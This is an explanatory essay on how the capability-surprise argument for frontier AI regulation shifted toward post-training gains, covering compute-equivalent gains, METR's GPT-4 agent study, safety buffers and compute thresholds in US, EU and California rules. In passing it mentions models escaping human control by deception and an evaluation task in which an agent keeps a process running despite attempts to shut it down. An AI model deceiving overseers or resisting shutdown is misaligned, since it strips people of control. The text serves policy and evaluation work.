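# How the capability-surprise argument for frontier AI regulation changed after 2023: post-training, scaffolds and reasoning models

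## The 2023 argument for regulating frontier models and the terms it uses

Frontier AI regulation means rules for *frontier models*, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability level of their time, though laws define the term differently. These models can write, answer questions and produce software across many subjects. One of the main arguments for regulating them starts from *capability surprise*, when a model has an ability that its developer, evaluators or regulators did not foresee. If the ability is dangerous, such as giving real help with making a biological weapon, it is much better to learn of it before the public can use the model.

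In 2023, proponents of this argument focused mostly on scale. Developers were training each generation of models with far more computation than the one before, and some abilities seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models. Since then, proponents have relied more on gains that come after the main stage of training. This shift affects whether a law can sensibly require a test of each model before release, because some of the gains come after the test.

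### How companies make and use a model

A frontier model is a set of *weights*, billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. What the model can do in practice depends on its weights and the software around them, and most terms in this subject describe ways of changing one or the other.

In *pretraining*, the first stage, the developer runs a vast amount of text and other data through M. M predicts the next fragment of each passage, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the prediction is off. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Engineers measure the work in operations (FLOP), and the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26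 FLOP. A *compute threshold* is an amount of training computation above which a legal duty or presumption applies. It appeals to legislators because the developer knows the amount, at least roughly, before training begins.

*Post-training* covers everything the developer does to the weights after that. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as a few thousand good answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning, M produces outputs, a scoring process rewards some and penalises others, and the weights are adjusted to make rewarded outputs more likely. The scores can come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or a program runs. A *reasoning model* is one trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem in a long chain of intermediate text before it answers.

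Suppose the developer now offers M through a chat window. A programmer pastes in a faulty function, M writes a corrected version, and the programmer copies it back and runs it to see whether it works. Running a model in this way is called inference, and the computation it takes is *inference compute* (also test-time compute). M can answer at once, or it can use more compute by writing pages of reasoning first, which often improves the answer. Bengio and colleagues reproduce results for a small research model called s1, which did substantially better on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions when it had more compute for each answer.

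The same weights can then go into a coding agent. The developer, or another company, writes a *scaffold*, which is software that gives M tools, a memory and a loop of actions. M can now open and edit any file in the code base, run the tests, read the error messages and try again until the tests pass. The scaffold does the copying, running and reporting back that the programmer used to do by hand, and M's weights are unchanged. Evaluators often describe the abilities of such agents with a *time horizon*, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

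Bengio and colleagues distinguish between a model and a system. In their terms, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. Testers may examine a model even though the public uses the whole system.

*Elicitation* is the effort to bring out a model's best performance so that a test does not understate what it can do. Language models once did badly at adding large numbers, but their performance jumped when researchers prompted them to work step by step. A tester who had used only the plain prompt would have wrongly concluded that the models lacked the ability. Similarly, someone who tests M only through the chat window may underestimate what it can do as a coding agent.

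Davidson and colleagues use *post-training enhancement* for any technique that raises performance after initial training, including tools, prompts and scaffolds that don't change the weights. The term is slightly unfortunate, since post-training in the narrow sense does change them. Davidson and colleagues express the size of an enhancement as a *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to give the same improvement. *Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that made it, before any external release or without one.

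### The argument of July 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues at length for targeted rules. The white paper was published on 6 July 2023 and had 24 authors, some from universities and policy institutes and some from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Not all of them endorsed every claim. In their summary of the paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager called it healthy for readers to suspect that company employees had tilted the content towards their employers' interests.

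"Frontier AI Regulation: Managing Emerging Risks to Public Safety" defined a frontier model as a highly capable model, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that *could* have abilities sufficient to threaten public safety severely. Its examples were enabling a non-expert to make new biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and escaping human control by deception. According to the paper, no model then in use had reached this level, but it was prudent to assume that the next generation might.

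Three difficulties shape the paper: abilities that nobody expected, safeguards that users can get around, and models that spread quickly once they exist. The authors call the difficulty about abilities the "unexpected capabilities problem". Together with the worry about spread, it yields an argument for testing that one can put in four lines (the authors make it in prose, so the wording here is a reconstruction):

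1. Dangerous abilities can appear in a new model without anyone having foreseen them.
2. Only deliberate and intensive testing will find them before they do harm.
3. Release is hard to undo.
4. Therefore a developer should assess each new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

Anderljung and colleagues argued that abilities appear unforeseen because particular abilities can improve quite suddenly, even though a model's average error on its training objective falls smoothly as developers add computation and data. Their examples of sudden improvement are arithmetic with remainders, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. A developer can therefore predict the next model's average error fairly well without knowing what the model will be able to do.

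The evidence for the claim about testing also complicates it. The paper notes that nobody can test exhaustively for everything a general-purpose model might be good at, and that releasing models to groups of users had been a key way of learning what they can do. Users kept discovering better prompts, and one found, years after GPT-3's release, that the string "solidgoldmagikarp" made it malfunction. These cases show that some abilities and faults take effort to find, but the public often makes that effort after release, whereas the argument depends on finding dangerous abilities before release. The premise is easiest to defend as the modest claim that testing finds some dangerous abilities that would otherwise go unnoticed.

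The premise that a model's release is hard to undo has the clearest support. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to the weights of its language model LLaMA, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. At the time, training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars and running one cost far less, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. The premise is weaker for a model that customers can use only through its developer's servers, because the developer can withdraw it. Even so, Anderljung and colleagues note that other developers commonly reproduced or improved on a newly announced result within one or two years.

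The conclusion also needs a premise that is missing from the four lines. A test before release protects the public only if the model people later use has roughly the abilities the testers measured. Discussion in 2023 focused mostly on the case of a larger model with a surprising new ability already in its weights. The premise seems safe to assume in that case, because the ability is present on the day of the test and a good enough tester can find it.

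### What the authors wanted governments to do

Anderljung and colleagues made three groups of proposals. Governments, companies, academics and civil society would develop safety standards together. Regulators would gain visibility into frontier development through disclosure duties, audits and whistleblower protections. Some mechanism would also make developers comply. They doubted that voluntary certification would be enough and considered giving a supervisory authority the power to fine companies or shut them out of the market.

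Licensing was the most demanding option that *Frontier AI Regulation* considered. The paper described it as justified only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches seemed inadequate, and warned that applying it to the models of 2023 could impose an excessive burden. A licence to deploy a model would resemble the approval of a medicine. A licence to develop one might also be needed, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies already use unreleased models internally.

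According to a footnote, a government could license either the activity or the entity. Much of the later legal debate is about that choice. A *model-keyed rule* imposes duties that are triggered by one identified model and that the developer must meet for that model, such as testing it before release. A *developer-keyed rule* imposes duties on a company because of its size or activity, regardless of which models it has. Lawyers also call this entity-based regulation.

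The paper also proposes a first set of standards. Under these standards, developers should assess each model's dangerous abilities and how reliably they can control it, have outside experts scrutinise it, and use the assessed risk to decide whether and how to deploy it. After release, they should monitor the model and reassess it when they learn something new. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 98% agreed that leading laboratories should test for dangerous abilities before deployment, and 97% agreed that testing should continue afterwards.

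*Frontier AI Regulation* suggested a compute threshold, for example 10^26 FLOP, as one of several options for deciding which models to regulate. It also identified two weaknesses of such a threshold. Better algorithms would make the same amount of computation yield more capable models each year, and someone could take a published model from just below the threshold and train it further.

### Fine-tuning, tools and prompts in the 2023 text

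It would be easy to tell the later history as if proponents first worried about scale and then, when reasoning models and agents arrived, discovered that abilities can also grow after training. The text of 2023 does not bear this out. In the same section that describes sudden jumps with scale, Anderljung and colleagues write that "post-deployment enhancements", meaning modifications to a model after its first release, can also cause jumps in capability that nobody accounted for. They list five techniques:

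- fine-tuning on data for a particular task
- telling the model to think step by step
- giving it external tools such as a calculator or a search engine
- using a language model to search for better prompts
- building the model into a larger program

The last of these is a scaffold, though the paper doesn't use that word, and the paper cites Auto-GPT, an early attempt to turn GPT-4 into an autonomous agent. The paper compares a model to a carpenter, whose abilities vary with the tools available. It observes that the model and tools together can improve while the model itself barely changes, as happens when M the chatbot becomes M the coding agent.

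Their draft standards take this into account. A model would avoid extra restrictions only if severe risk was very unlikely "even assuming substantial post-deployment enhancements". If uncertainty about future enhancements made the assessment inconclusive, the developer would limit who could obtain the weights and monitor the model for a period, perhaps twelve months, before treating it as safe. Developers would repeat a lighter assessment regularly, for instance every three months, and before any large update. In their short summary, Anderljung and colleagues also list fine-tuning, tool use and prompt engineering alongside sudden jumps as sources of unexpected abilities, and ask for testing both before and after deployment.

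So the later change was in emphasis, which in 2023 was still on scale. The white paper's summary singles out models trained with substantially more computation than any before them as the ones to worry about. Its chart illustrating surprise shows abilities rising with scale, and one of its proposed standards would limit the increase in training compute between generations to a set multiple. Its list of techniques also omits two later developments. The first is training models by reinforcement learning to reason at length. The list includes step-by-step reasoning only as a phrase that a user adds to a prompt. The second is spending far more on inference to make a model more capable. The white paper treats inference as cheap compared with training, which matters to its argument because it lets many people use a dangerous model.

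Researchers disagreed about whether abilities really jump with scale, which gave proponents a further reason to rely less on such jumps. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, had called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and become smooth curves under measures that give partial credit. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) and several newer studies, which Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) review in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, found jumps that remain under smoother measures, and the question is still open. Anderljung and colleagues answered the objection by arguing that all-or-nothing results are often what matters (a sum is right or wrong) and that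 nobody knows in advance which smooth measure would predict them. Even so, a case for legislation is stronger if it doesn't depend on resolving this dispute.

Gains from enhancements are harder to attribute to the choice of metric. For example, a model might fail at a task in a chat window but complete it when given a terminal and an hour to work.

### The revised argument

Bengio and colleagues find that improvements since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, whereas earlier improvements came largely from bigger models, more data and more training compute. Larger pretraining runs still help. They add that the effective capabilities of reasoning systems can change after initial development, because these systems improve as users allocate more computation. Some outside researchers have also fine-tuned highly capable models with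 as few as 1,000 examples generated with a stronger model.

In the same form as before, the revised argument reads:

1. A model's dangerous abilities can rise after pretraining, through reinforcement learning, fine-tuning, tools, scaffolds and larger inference budgets, and nobody can reliably foresee by how much.
2. Only deliberate testing will find these abilities before they do harm, and the testers must elicit them with tools and budgets comparable to those that users will have.
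3. Release is hard to undo, and after it people outside the company can add enhancements of their own.
4. Therefore a developer should assess each model before release, with an allowance for later gains, and assess it again as new enhancements appear.

The first premise is now better supported than the version it replaced, at least in its claim that abilities rise. The argument also depends on a separate claim, that the size of the rise is hard to predict, because a gain that developers and regulators expected is not a capability surprise, however large it is.

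"After pretraining" also covers two different situations. When M's developer spends months on reinforcement learning and then releases the result, the gain comes before release, and a test at release can detect it. However, any rule that uses pretraining compute to estimate M's abilities becomes less reliable. When somebody builds a better scaffold for M a year later, or can now afford a hundred times as much inference, the gain comes after the test as well. This second case undermines the original argument's unstated premise that the abilities people use are roughly the abilities the testers measured.

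Even if a model's abilities do not rise after a test, passing the test does not prove that the model is safe. In *AI governance challenges part 1*, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, gives the example of testing whether a model can lie. One lie in a hundred trials is strong evidence that it can, but a hundred honest answers show only that it did not lie in those hundred situations. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026), benchmarks may also leave out the tools, users and permissions that determine what a system does outside the test.

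Later gains widen this asymmetry. Suppose testers examine M in March, with a chat window and short answers, and find that it cannot break into a computer network. In September someone gives the same weights a terminal, a better scaffold and a much larger budget, and now it can. The March result was correct under the March conditions. Had the testers found the ability in March, the finding would still hold in September, since nothing in between took the ability away. A negative result can become outdated, and when testers report one, nobody knows how long it will hold.

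In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues proposed leaving a margin for enhancements and testing again every few months. To set the margin, somebody has to estimate how much future enhancements will add, which is hard according to the revised argument. Repeat tests work only if the developer can still restrict or withdraw the model after a bad result, which is impossible once the weights are public.

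## First measurements of gains made after training, 2023–2024

In December 2023, four researchers, including Tom Davidson of the funder Open Philanthropy and Pablo Villalobos of the research group Epoch AI, published an early estimate of how much enhancements made after training add. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) used published results on more than a dozen techniques, with no new experiments, to estimate how much larger a training run would have produced the same improvement. The main finding, according to Epoch AI's summary of the same title, is that some techniques give the same improvement as increasing training compute by 5 to 20 times, at less than 1% of the cost.

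These figures describe models from 2023 and earlier. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives separate forecasts for agents with low and high elicitation, and evaluators in 2026 varied budgets and scaffolds directly.

Davidson and colleagues sorted the techniques into five classes. Tool enhancements teach a model to use external tools, such as a calculator or a web browser. Prompting enhancements change the input text, for example by adding a few solved problems. Scaffolding enhancements include programs that pass information between several copies of the model. In solution selection, the model produces many answers and one is chosen, for example by a majority vote or by a second model that grades them. Data enhancements supply more or better data for fine-tuning. The classes overlap, since many agents also generate several answers and choose among them.

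### How to calculate a compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten extra points on a reading test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson and colleagues therefore converted every improvement into training compute, in four steps:

1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance *p\** of a model trained with the same compute *C*, with the enhancement.
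3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach *p\**.
4. Divide. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′/C*.

The definition assumes that developers trained all these models optimally, so that no other way of spending *C* would have given a better score.

Step 3 is the hard one, because nobody trains a series of large models just to find *C′*. Davidson and colleagues mostly looked for cases where a small model with the enhancement had beaten a larger model without it. Toolformer is a language model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It outscored GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. Toolformer had taken about 1.5×10^22 operations to train and GPT-3 about 3.1×10^23, roughly 20 times as many. Since Toolformer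 scored higher, the gain on those tests was more than 20. Where a paper reported results for several model sizes, the researchers could instead fit a curve of score against compute and read *C′* off it.

A selection of their estimates:

| Technique (class) | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as share of training compute | Cost of each answer, as multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
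| Toolformer (tools) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | about 0.1% | 1 |
| A few solved examples in the prompt (prompting) | over 26 on one group of language tests; about 2 on two others | none | 5 to 50 |
| Step-by-step reasoning (prompting) | about 9 on school mathematics problems | none | up to 10 |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions (scaffolding) | over 10 on a programming test | none | about 80 |
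| A trained verifier that picks the best of 100 answers (selection) | over 26 on school mathematics problems | about 0.05% | 200 |
| Fine-tuning on cleaned scientific papers (data) | about 5 on easier science and mathematics tests; over 67 on harder ones | about 10% | 1 |
| InstructGPT, fine-tuning on human demonstrations and preferences (data) | over 3,900 at following instructions; none on many language tests | about 0.3% | 1 |

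Suppose M's developer trains it with 6×10^24 operations and then finds an enhancement with a gain of 5 on some task. On that task, M now performs like an unenhanced model trained with five times as many operations, or 3×10^25. With a gain of 20, it performs like one trained with 1.2×10^26, which is above the 10^26 threshold that Anderljung and colleagues had suggested. If the enhancement took 1% as many operations as the original training, M's own total has risen only to 6.06×10^24.

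The low cost of these improvements also means that more people can make them. Few companies could afford to train a model like GPT-4, but a scaffold like LATS needs no training. It makes each answer about 80 times as expensive, which matters to a company with millions of customers but not to one person who wants one dangerous answer. Rules aimed at large training runs would miss such work, so Davidson and colleagues wanted governance to cover enhancements and deployment too.

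### Why the gains do not multiply or carry over

Multiplying the gains in the table does not give a credible estimate of their combined effect. A few solved examples (26), step-by-step reasoning (9) and a verifier (26) would give a combined gain of about 6,000, and M would perform like a model trained with more than 3×10^28 operations.

Each factor is the multiple of training compute that would match a technique's gain, and it applies only to one test and one size of model. The 26 for solved examples comes from general language tests, and the 26 for the verifier comes from school mathematics. Even on a single test, techniques often correct the same mistakes. If step-by-step reasoning has already removed most of M's arithmetic errors, a verifier has fewer of them left to catch.

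In AlphaCode, a programming system, some added techniques helped much more than others. Its developers added six techniques one after another to a model with about a billion weights, which generated 1,000 candidate solutions to each problem. The share of problems solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. One addition raised it by about four percentage points and another by about two, while three of the others lowered it slightly. All six together had a compute-equivalent gain of about 6. Although the largest gains they found came from combinations of techniques, Davidson and colleagues suspected that diminishing returns were general. They lacked the data to show it because few papers report results for techniques both separately and together.

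A gain on one task is also a poor guide to gains on others. Toolformer had a translation tool but still didn't translate significantly better. A method for looking up similar text had a gain of 43 on one collection of writing and almost none on two others. InstructGPT's figure of 3,900 comes from the preferences of human judges, which its developers had trained it to satisfy. A large gain on school mathematics is weak evidence about whether M could help someone make a weapon.

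The measure also varies too much with the choice of models and tests to base a law on. The estimate of 9 for step-by-step reasoning comes from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little data for its size. A better-trained large model would have scored higher without the technique, so the estimate is too high. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models from Anthropic, they got values between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. On the eighth, the larger model did worse than the smaller one, so the result was meaningless.

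A large gain can also mean that training compute barely raises scores on the test in question, so *C′* has to be enormous to match even a modest improvement. One fitted curve gave a gain of 1,200,000 for cleaned data plus majority voting on a set of competition mathematics problems, and Davidson and colleagues called some of the estimated gains implausibly high. Researchers also tend to publish the tests on which their technique performs best.

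Compute-equivalent gain often cannot be applied to scaffolds. A language model without tools cannot run a chemistry experiment however long its developer trains it, so there is no *C′* to estimate. The measure works best for modest improvements at things the model could already do and worst for new abilities. This is a problem for the revised capability-surprise argument, which depends heavily on agents.

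Davidson and colleagues knew all this and placed little weight on any single number. Their more defensible claim is that, taken together, the results suggest cheap work after training could often match the gains from 10 to 100 times more pretraining, at least on selected tests.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4 agents

METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, published an experiment on the same question in March 2024. It assembled 195 tasks in 12 families. Agents had to repair faulty servers, build small web services, solve programming puzzles, answer difficult science questions with web access, and keep a process running while another program tried to shut it down. Question answering and reasoning made up about 60% of the weight. METR did not intend the tasks as a test of dangerous abilities, but hoped that gains on them would give some indication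 of gains on such a test.

METR designed the study to separate the effects of OpenAI's work from those of its own. It first ran three versions of GPT-4 (the raw pretrained model, the March 2023 release and the June 2023 update) in the same simple scaffold, which could execute commands and Python code. METR also put a short demonstration in the raw model's prompt. It left out GPT-4 Turbo because that model probably came from a different pretrained model, which would have made the comparison less clear.

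METR then kept the June model and improved the scaffold in three rounds. It first switched to OpenAI's format for calling tools, then added tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. Finally, it had the agent propose eight actions at every step and use a reward model to pick the best. The reward model was a version of the same model fine-tuned on 8,947 human ratings. Every agent could use up to 500,000 tokens (fragments of text) per task, and performance had levelled off by that point.

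The raw model succeeded on 5% (±2 points) of the weighted tasks, and the June version on 30% (±6 points). METR put the gain from OpenAI's post-training at 26 percentage points, about as much as METR's best agent gained when it ran on GPT-4 instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Davidson and colleagues had used rough estimates of 2×10^24 training operations for GPT-3.5 and 2×10^25 for GPT-4. On those figures, OpenAI's post-training was equivalent to roughly a tenfold increase in training compute, although GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 surely differed in other ways.

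METR's own three rounds of work raised the success rate from 30% to 38%, but a gain of 8 percentage points was not statistically significant with this many tasks. Two publicly available agent scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model.

The large gain shows that testing a model too early can understate its abilities. A test of GPT-4 straight after pretraining, with the same simple scaffold, would have found about a sixth of the success rate that the June 2023 version reached. That version was an update to a model already on sale.

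The small gain is more reassuring. If a competent developer has already made most of the easy improvements, a test of the finished model is a fair guide to what customers will get out of it, at least for a while. METR's additions also look modest beside the table above partly because METR started with a model that OpenAI had already tuned, while many of the baselines Davidson and colleagues used had little or no tuning.

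The experiment shows that one skilled team with limited access did not add very much, but it doesn't show that outsiders can add nothing. METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's customer interface, and thieves with the weights could do more. It had not tried several obvious techniques, and dangerous tasks may be further from what OpenAI had already optimised for, which would leave more room for improvement. METR itself expected "substantial headroom to remain". Its result was not statistically significant, but is still compatible with a real gain of 8 points or more. On the other hand, the 26 points may be too high, because METR had spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model and had picked tasks of a difficulty likely to show differences between these agents.

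### The safety margin

The margin is older than these measurements. Anthropic (2023) included one in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments that took effect in September 2023. Anthropic promised to test its models for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which counts better training methods as if they were additional computation. It would also test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The tests were meant to give early warning, with a "safety buffer" of a factor of six in effective compute before the level of real concern. Because the buffer was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, a model should not go from a clean result to a dangerous ability before the next test.

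Anthropic made the warning easy to trigger. For autonomous abilities, a model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half of the tasks was enough to trigger the warning. Anthropic also counted abilities that a model could reach with known post-training techniques costing less than 1% as much as its training.

Anthropic's buffer, a factor of six, mainly protected against going too far during training. Davidson and colleagues cited this policy but wanted a buffer in decisions about release, to cover enhancements that somebody might invent later. They argued that testers should use the best enhancements available and treat the result as a lower bound on what the model could do. They added that a developer who monitors use of the model and can block risky enhancements might need a smaller buffer.

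A sixfold buffer looks small next to gains of 5 to 20 times. The comparison is loose, however, because effective compute describes a model's general ability, while a compute-equivalent gain describes its performance on one test. Anthropic partly foresaw the problem, noting in its policy that higher risk levels might require a more conservative buffer because of the pace of progress in post-training and elicitation.

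METR's example protocol (2024) provided a way to calculate the margin. An evaluator measures the model's score as a time horizon, then raises it to allow for a larger training run or for months of further elicitation. The evaluator compares the adjusted score with the threshold for the action the developer is considering. Publishing the weights requires a different adjustment from internal use, because outsiders can fine-tune the model once the weights are public.

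METR did not think it could defend a general set of thresholds, but it offered one deliberately cautious figure of one hour. If the measured score was below that, none of the actions METR considered, including a further fourfold increase in scale, seemed likely to carry more than a 0.1% risk of catastrophe.

The evaluator must also decide which failures to count. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) recommend correcting failures that a little more work would obviously fix, such as a refusal or a badly formatted command, and leaving those with no obvious remedy, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept. At the end, evaluators declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and believe the margin is sufficient. Ideally, another team later tries to prove them wrong. METR regarded a month of unsuccessful effort as moderately good evidence that nobody else would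 find huge gains with few resources. But the team might have missed a simple trick, and general progress with agents might make the same improvement easy a year later.

In May 2024 Google DeepMind adopted a similar approach in its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Its warning tests were meant to flag a model before it came within either interval of a critical level of ability. Google DeepMind counted gains from "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and scaffolding as part of a model's capabilities, but this excluded unexpected gains.

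### A forecast of later gains

Whether adding a margin can make a pre-release test adequate depends on how quickly enhancements accumulate for a model whose weights no longer change. In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate this rate in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, as part of SaferAI's risk assessment work. They had in mind models whose weights had been published or stolen.

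They started from the estimates of Davidson and colleagues, added further techniques and adjusted each gain to a hypothetical average task. To avoid simple multiplication, they gave each technique a guessed "composability", which says how much of its gain survives when others are already in use. They then ranked the classes by total gain, from *C₀* for the largest down to *C₄*, and combined them as

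*C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.216 × C₄^0.13*

Each exponent in the formula is 0.6 times the one before, so each further class counts for less. Lifland and colleagues' totals for late 2023 were 169 for data, 161 for solution selection, 45 for prompting, 44 for scaffolding and 16 for tools. Multiplying these totals gives about 860 million. The formula gives roughly 45,000, which is still hard to take literally. Lifland and colleagues themselves doubted that any set of enhancements could make GPT-2 match GPT-4 at competitive programming, so they put GPT-2's maximum gain there at less than 10,000.

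The estimated trend was about a tenfold gain a year. But the constant of 0.6 was a guess, and other values the researchers considered defensible gave gains of between 4-fold and 40-fold a year. If we ignore the difference in units, a sixfold buffer would last about nine months at the tenfold rate, less than six months at the fastest rate and nearly sixteen months at the slowest.

That range covers only one of the guesses. Part of the apparent trend comes from growing spending on inference, so it is too steep for anyone with a fixed budget. It also leaves out techniques that nobody could quantify. Lifland and colleagues expected these errors to roughly cancel and returns for any one model to diminish over time. In one case, though, the gains from two techniques seemed to multiply. On a test of questions that need several facts, the LATS and ReAct scaffolds together gained slightly more than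 the product of their separate gains. They calculated this from a scaling curve drawn through two models.

Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the trend too seriously and concluded that the existing data were insufficient. During the project, they also came to think that compute-equivalent gain had serious flaws, especially over long periods. They recommended experiments that keep one model fixed, add enhancements in different combinations, and track raw performance on tests related to dangerous abilities.

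## Rules of 2023–2024 that identified models by training compute

While researchers were trying to measure gains made after training, governments were deciding how to pick out the models they wanted to regulate. Three instruments of 2023 and 2024 relied mainly on training compute:

| Instrument | Threshold | Duties above the threshold | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (United States, October 2023) | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Reports to the federal government, including safety test results | Revoked in January 2025 |
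| AI Act (European Union, 2024) | More than 10^25 operations | Notification, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity, unless the provider rebuts a presumption of systemic risk | Duties apply from August 2025 |
| Senate Bill 1047 (California, 2024) | More than 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | A safety protocol before training, a risk assessment before use or release, and yearly audits | Vetoed in September 2024 |

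M was trained with 6×10^24 operations, so it would have fallen below all three thresholds, no matter how much it was later improved by enhancements that used little compute. The drafters knew about this problem and dealt with it in different ways.

### Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order defined a "dual-use foundation model" mostly by what it could do. According to the order's text in the Federal Register (2023), such a model had at least tens of billions of weights and performed well at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A model also qualified if it "could be easily modified to exhibit" that performance, and safeguards against misuse did not exempt any model.

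Until the Department of Commerce set its own technical conditions, companies had to report only on models above the compute thresholds. A model trained with 5×10^25 operations therefore did not have to be reported, even if it met the definition because someone could easily make it dangerous.

The order did not define training, so it was unclear whether fine-tuning compute counted. It also had no rule for when a modified model became a new one. Only companies that were developing these models or intended to had to report, so someone who merely built a scaffold around another company's model did not. For models with published weights, the order only required Commerce to consult the public about the risks, including those from fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

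Commerce went a little further in a rule it proposed in September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would report every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months, including any changes since their last report. A company that no longer met the criteria could stop only after seven quarterly reports without changes. Officials might have learned of a large round of fine-tuning from these reports without having to decide whether it had produced a new model. But President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

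### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's strictest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a model can get this label under Article 51 by having "high impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 operations. The model's provider (the company responsible for it) must notify the European Commission within two weeks, but may argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

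The Commission can also designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or impact. Its criteria include the number of weights, the quality of the training data and the number of users. A small model could therefore come under the rules, but only after someone noticed that it was dangerous.

Because the Act counts "cumulative" computation, the total can include post-training. Recital 111, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, includes computation used to enhance a model "prior to deployment", such as fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. If M's developer follows the 6×10^24 operations of pretraining with 5×10^24 operations of reinforcement learning before releasing M, the total is 1.1×10^25 and the presumption applies. If the reinforcement learning takes place a year after release, the recital's wording does not clearly cover it. Improving a model's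 scaffold does not add to the total, either before or after release.

Article 51 does not specify how much fine-tuning makes a new model. The Commission adopted guidelines on the scope of the duties on 18 July 2025, according to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Under those guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model generally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Almost none of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied used close to that much compute.

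### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) dealt with modified models in much more detail. It defined a "covered model" as one above both a compute threshold and a cost threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, using what they called an optimistic price for chips. At that price, the cost threshold was the stricter of the two, and a model would have needed about 1.4×10^26 operations to qualify.

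Under the bill, a fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Whoever did the fine-tuning became a "developer" with the full set of duties.

Smaller changes produced a "covered model derivative", and the original developer kept much of the responsibility for it. Derivatives included unmodified copies, copies changed by means other than fine-tuning, and copies combined with other software, which would include most agents. The developer had to test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure. It also had to take reasonable care to prevent such harm. The duty to be able to shut models down covered only derivatives under the developer's control, since a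 developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded.

The bill's definition of a derivative has an odd gap. It includes copies fine-tuned with 3×10^25 operations or less only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. At Heim and Koessler's price, a literal reading covers fine-tuning between roughly 1.4×10^25 and 3×10^25 operations and leaves out all the cheap fine-tuning that anyone would do. This may have been a drafting slip. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, describes the bill as treating any covered model fine-tuned below the compute threshold as a derivative.

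The testing rules partly closed the gap. They used a separate term, "post-training modification", for changing a model's capabilities "by any means", including fine-tuning, tools, other software and the removal of safeguards. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety protocol detailing how its tests would assess the risks of such modifications, and it had to review the protocol every year to account for changes in the model's capabilities. An early version of the rules counted a hazardous capability even if it would appear only after fine-tuning, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

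SB 1047 would have put much of the revised capability-surprise argument into law. Developers would have had to test a model, with later enhancements in mind, before releasing it or using it internally for anything beyond training and evaluation. They would also have had to reassess its capabilities and safeguards each year. Estimating how much later enhancements would add is hard, and the bill left this to the developer's "reasonable care". It is also unclear whether giving an unchanged model a larger inference budget would have counted as modifying its capabilities.

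### The case for thresholds

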